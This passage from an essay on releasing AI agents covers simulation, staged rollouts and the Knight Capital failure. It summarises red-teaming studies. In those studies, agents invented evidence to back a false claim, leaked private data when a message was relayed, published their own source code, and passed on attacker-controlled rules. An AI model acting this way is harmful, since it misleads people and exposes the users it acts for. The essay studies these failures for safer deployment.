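The large multipliers are a serious weakness. If the average price measured at 10 per cent is wrong by 10 cents, the prediction changes by 8 euros. Taking more measurements helps, but the method generally assumes there are no thresholds, so it would miss the failures that small releases can't show. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) finds that combining data from several steps reduces the error from interference, though a large error can remain if the company never goes beyond a low share. Grouping connected users during the rollout may improve such estimates, according to *Analysis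 of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024).

### Microsoft's simulated market and its live platform

In Magentic Marketplace, some of the best models resisted manipulation almost completely. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) reports that agents did much worse in tests on a live internal platform. Over 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged private messages and traded goods. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They had accumulated weeks of conversations before the tests.

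In one test, a false claim about an agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, after the researchers prompted a few of them to support it. The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of these. Others invented evidence, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. In another test, a single message passed through all six agents in the group, and each gave away private data. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, until the agents reached limits on their actions.

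Good habits spread as well. One agent's post about privacy became one of the most popular on the platform, and other agents later echoed it when refusing attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging for the platform, but it makes testing harder because testers can't reset a live population and try again.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two studies, calling Claude Sonnet 4.5 "nearly immune" to the attacks in the simulated market and noting that even GPT-5 struggled on the live platform. But the platform ran only OpenAI's models, so nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have done there. The attacks were also different, and a rumour could not have spread among the customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace. A simulation with a forum and private messages might well have revealed the same failures as the live platform, though the weeks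 of shared history would have been harder to reproduce.

Huang and colleagues then returned to simulation, with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. In 1,000 rounds between two copies of GPT-5.1, both sides always came out ahead. When the buyer used unusual tactics from about 30,000 that a language model had generated, the seller sometimes sold at a loss. The researchers may therefore have tried too narrow a range of attacks in the first simulated market, making some models look safer than they were.

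### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* tested six agents on isolated servers for two weeks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, shared chat channels and control of their own computers, and twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases of failure and at least ten significant security breaches.

Some failures depended on details that a simulation would probably leave out. One agent misread the labels on its own messages in a chat channel, concluded that a second copy of itself was writing them, and published its source code to compare the two. Another recognised an impostor in one channel but accepted the same person in a new channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation. Neither failure could have happened in a simulation with a single, perfectly labelled channel.

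Others would show up only in a long test. When a researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other, they went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Without being asked, one agent also passed another agent a document of rules that an attacker controlled.

The paper also reports attacks that failed. An agent refused to spread a malicious message to others, and one agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious request, after which both agreed to be more careful. The researchers looked for possible failures without trying to measure how often they occur, so the eleven cases give no failure rate to compare with a simulation's. The set-up was also unreliable, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Many products are like this in their early days, but the results are a poor guide to how a polished product would behave.

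### When the release itself causes the failure

A staged rollout is also a change to a live system, and it can go wrong even if the new software works. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened to a large American trading firm.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme due to start on 1 August 2012. From 27 July, its staff copied the new code to a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function, so the same instruction did different things on different servers.

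On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over 460 million dollars. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

Copying the code in stages gave little protection, because the programme hadn't started and no customer orders were using the new function yet. On the morning the programme started, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

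Staff made things worse when they tried to reverse the update. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let orders activate the old function there too. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the failure, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A company releasing AI agents should simulate both the rollout, including old and new versions running side by side, and the market once the rollout is complete. It should also rehearse the rollback, because switching off a pricing agent doesn't withdraw the offers it has made or erase what other agents have stored about it.

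### Choosing how to release an agent

The right mix of simulation and rollout depends on the harm the agent could do and on how much the company knows about it. It can work through four points in order:

1. **Reversibility.** The company lists the worst plausible harms and checks which ones it can undo. It can refund an overcharge, but it can't take back leaked medical records. Evidence about irreversible harm has to come before the release, and the agent should start without the permissions that could cause it.
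2. **Speed.** The loss before a stop is roughly the loss per minute times the minutes needed to notice and react. Knight lost about 10 million dollars a minute, so even a ten-minute response would have cost 100 million. Harm that grows this fast needs an automatic stop.
3. **Adoption threshold.** The company simulates shares from 1 to 100 per cent to see where failures begin. If they begin above the first steps of the rollout, it should release the agent to everyone in one small, separate market before widening it elsewhere.
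4. **Quality of the simulation.** If earlier forecasts were accurate, the company can take larger steps. If it has no such record, it needs small steps, long waits and a cap on the agent's share.

For four kinds of agent on the kettle website, this could lead to the following choices:

| Agent's task | Main concern | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Writing product descriptions | Slow harm that is easy to correct | Short simulation, then 1% of sellers |
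| Setting prices | Fast harm, with a simulated threshold at 15% | Full simulation, then one whole product category with an automatic stop |
| Handling private customer data | Irreversible harm | Simulation, silent running and internal use, then real customers with few permissions |
| Negotiating with agents that nobody can simulate well | Unknown threshold | Small steps, with a cap on the share |

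Testing a whole category harms real sellers and customers if the simulated failure occurs. The platform should pick a small category and agree in advance to compensate those harmed. It may also decide not to release the agent at all if a price war is likely.

### Using the simulation to set the alarms

Before each step, the platform can simulate the market at the agent's new share and record the normal range of everything it plans to monitor. Suppose R stays between 0.25 and 0.42 on 99 per cent of failure-free simulated days with the agent at 5 per cent. The platform would then set its alarm to go off when R leaves that range.

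If R is then 0.6 in the real market, nothing has gone wrong yet, and an ordinary rollback rule based on prices would let the release continue. But if R still rises in proportion to the share, it will reach 1 at a share of 5 / 0.6, or about 8.3 per cent, so the planned step to 10 per cent would start a price war. The platform should stop and correct the simulation first. It should also stop if R is 0.1, because the simulation is then wrong about how sellers react, even if the lower figure looks reassuring.

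The early rollout steps check the simulation against real results, and the simulation covers the shares that the rollout hasn't reached. The combination may still miss a failure with a different cause. For example, if sellers start sharing a list of customers who haggle, R may stay at 0.33 throughout.

Too many alarms are also a problem, as Knight's unread emails showed. If each of 20 alarms goes off on 1 per cent of normal days, staff would get a false alarm about every five days and would soon learn to ignore them. The platform could monitor a few measures that change early in the runs that fail, and raise an alarm only if the change lasts for several hours.

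The tester also has to check that the alarm comes early enough. In simulated runs that end in a price war, the tester can measure the time between the alarm and when ten per cent of sellers are selling below cost. If this is usually six hours and a rollback takes two, the platform usually has time to act. The tester should then switch the agent off during a simulated price war and see whether prices recover. If the older programs keep prices low, a rollback won't undo the harm, and the platform has to treat a price war as irreversible when it chooses how to release the agent.
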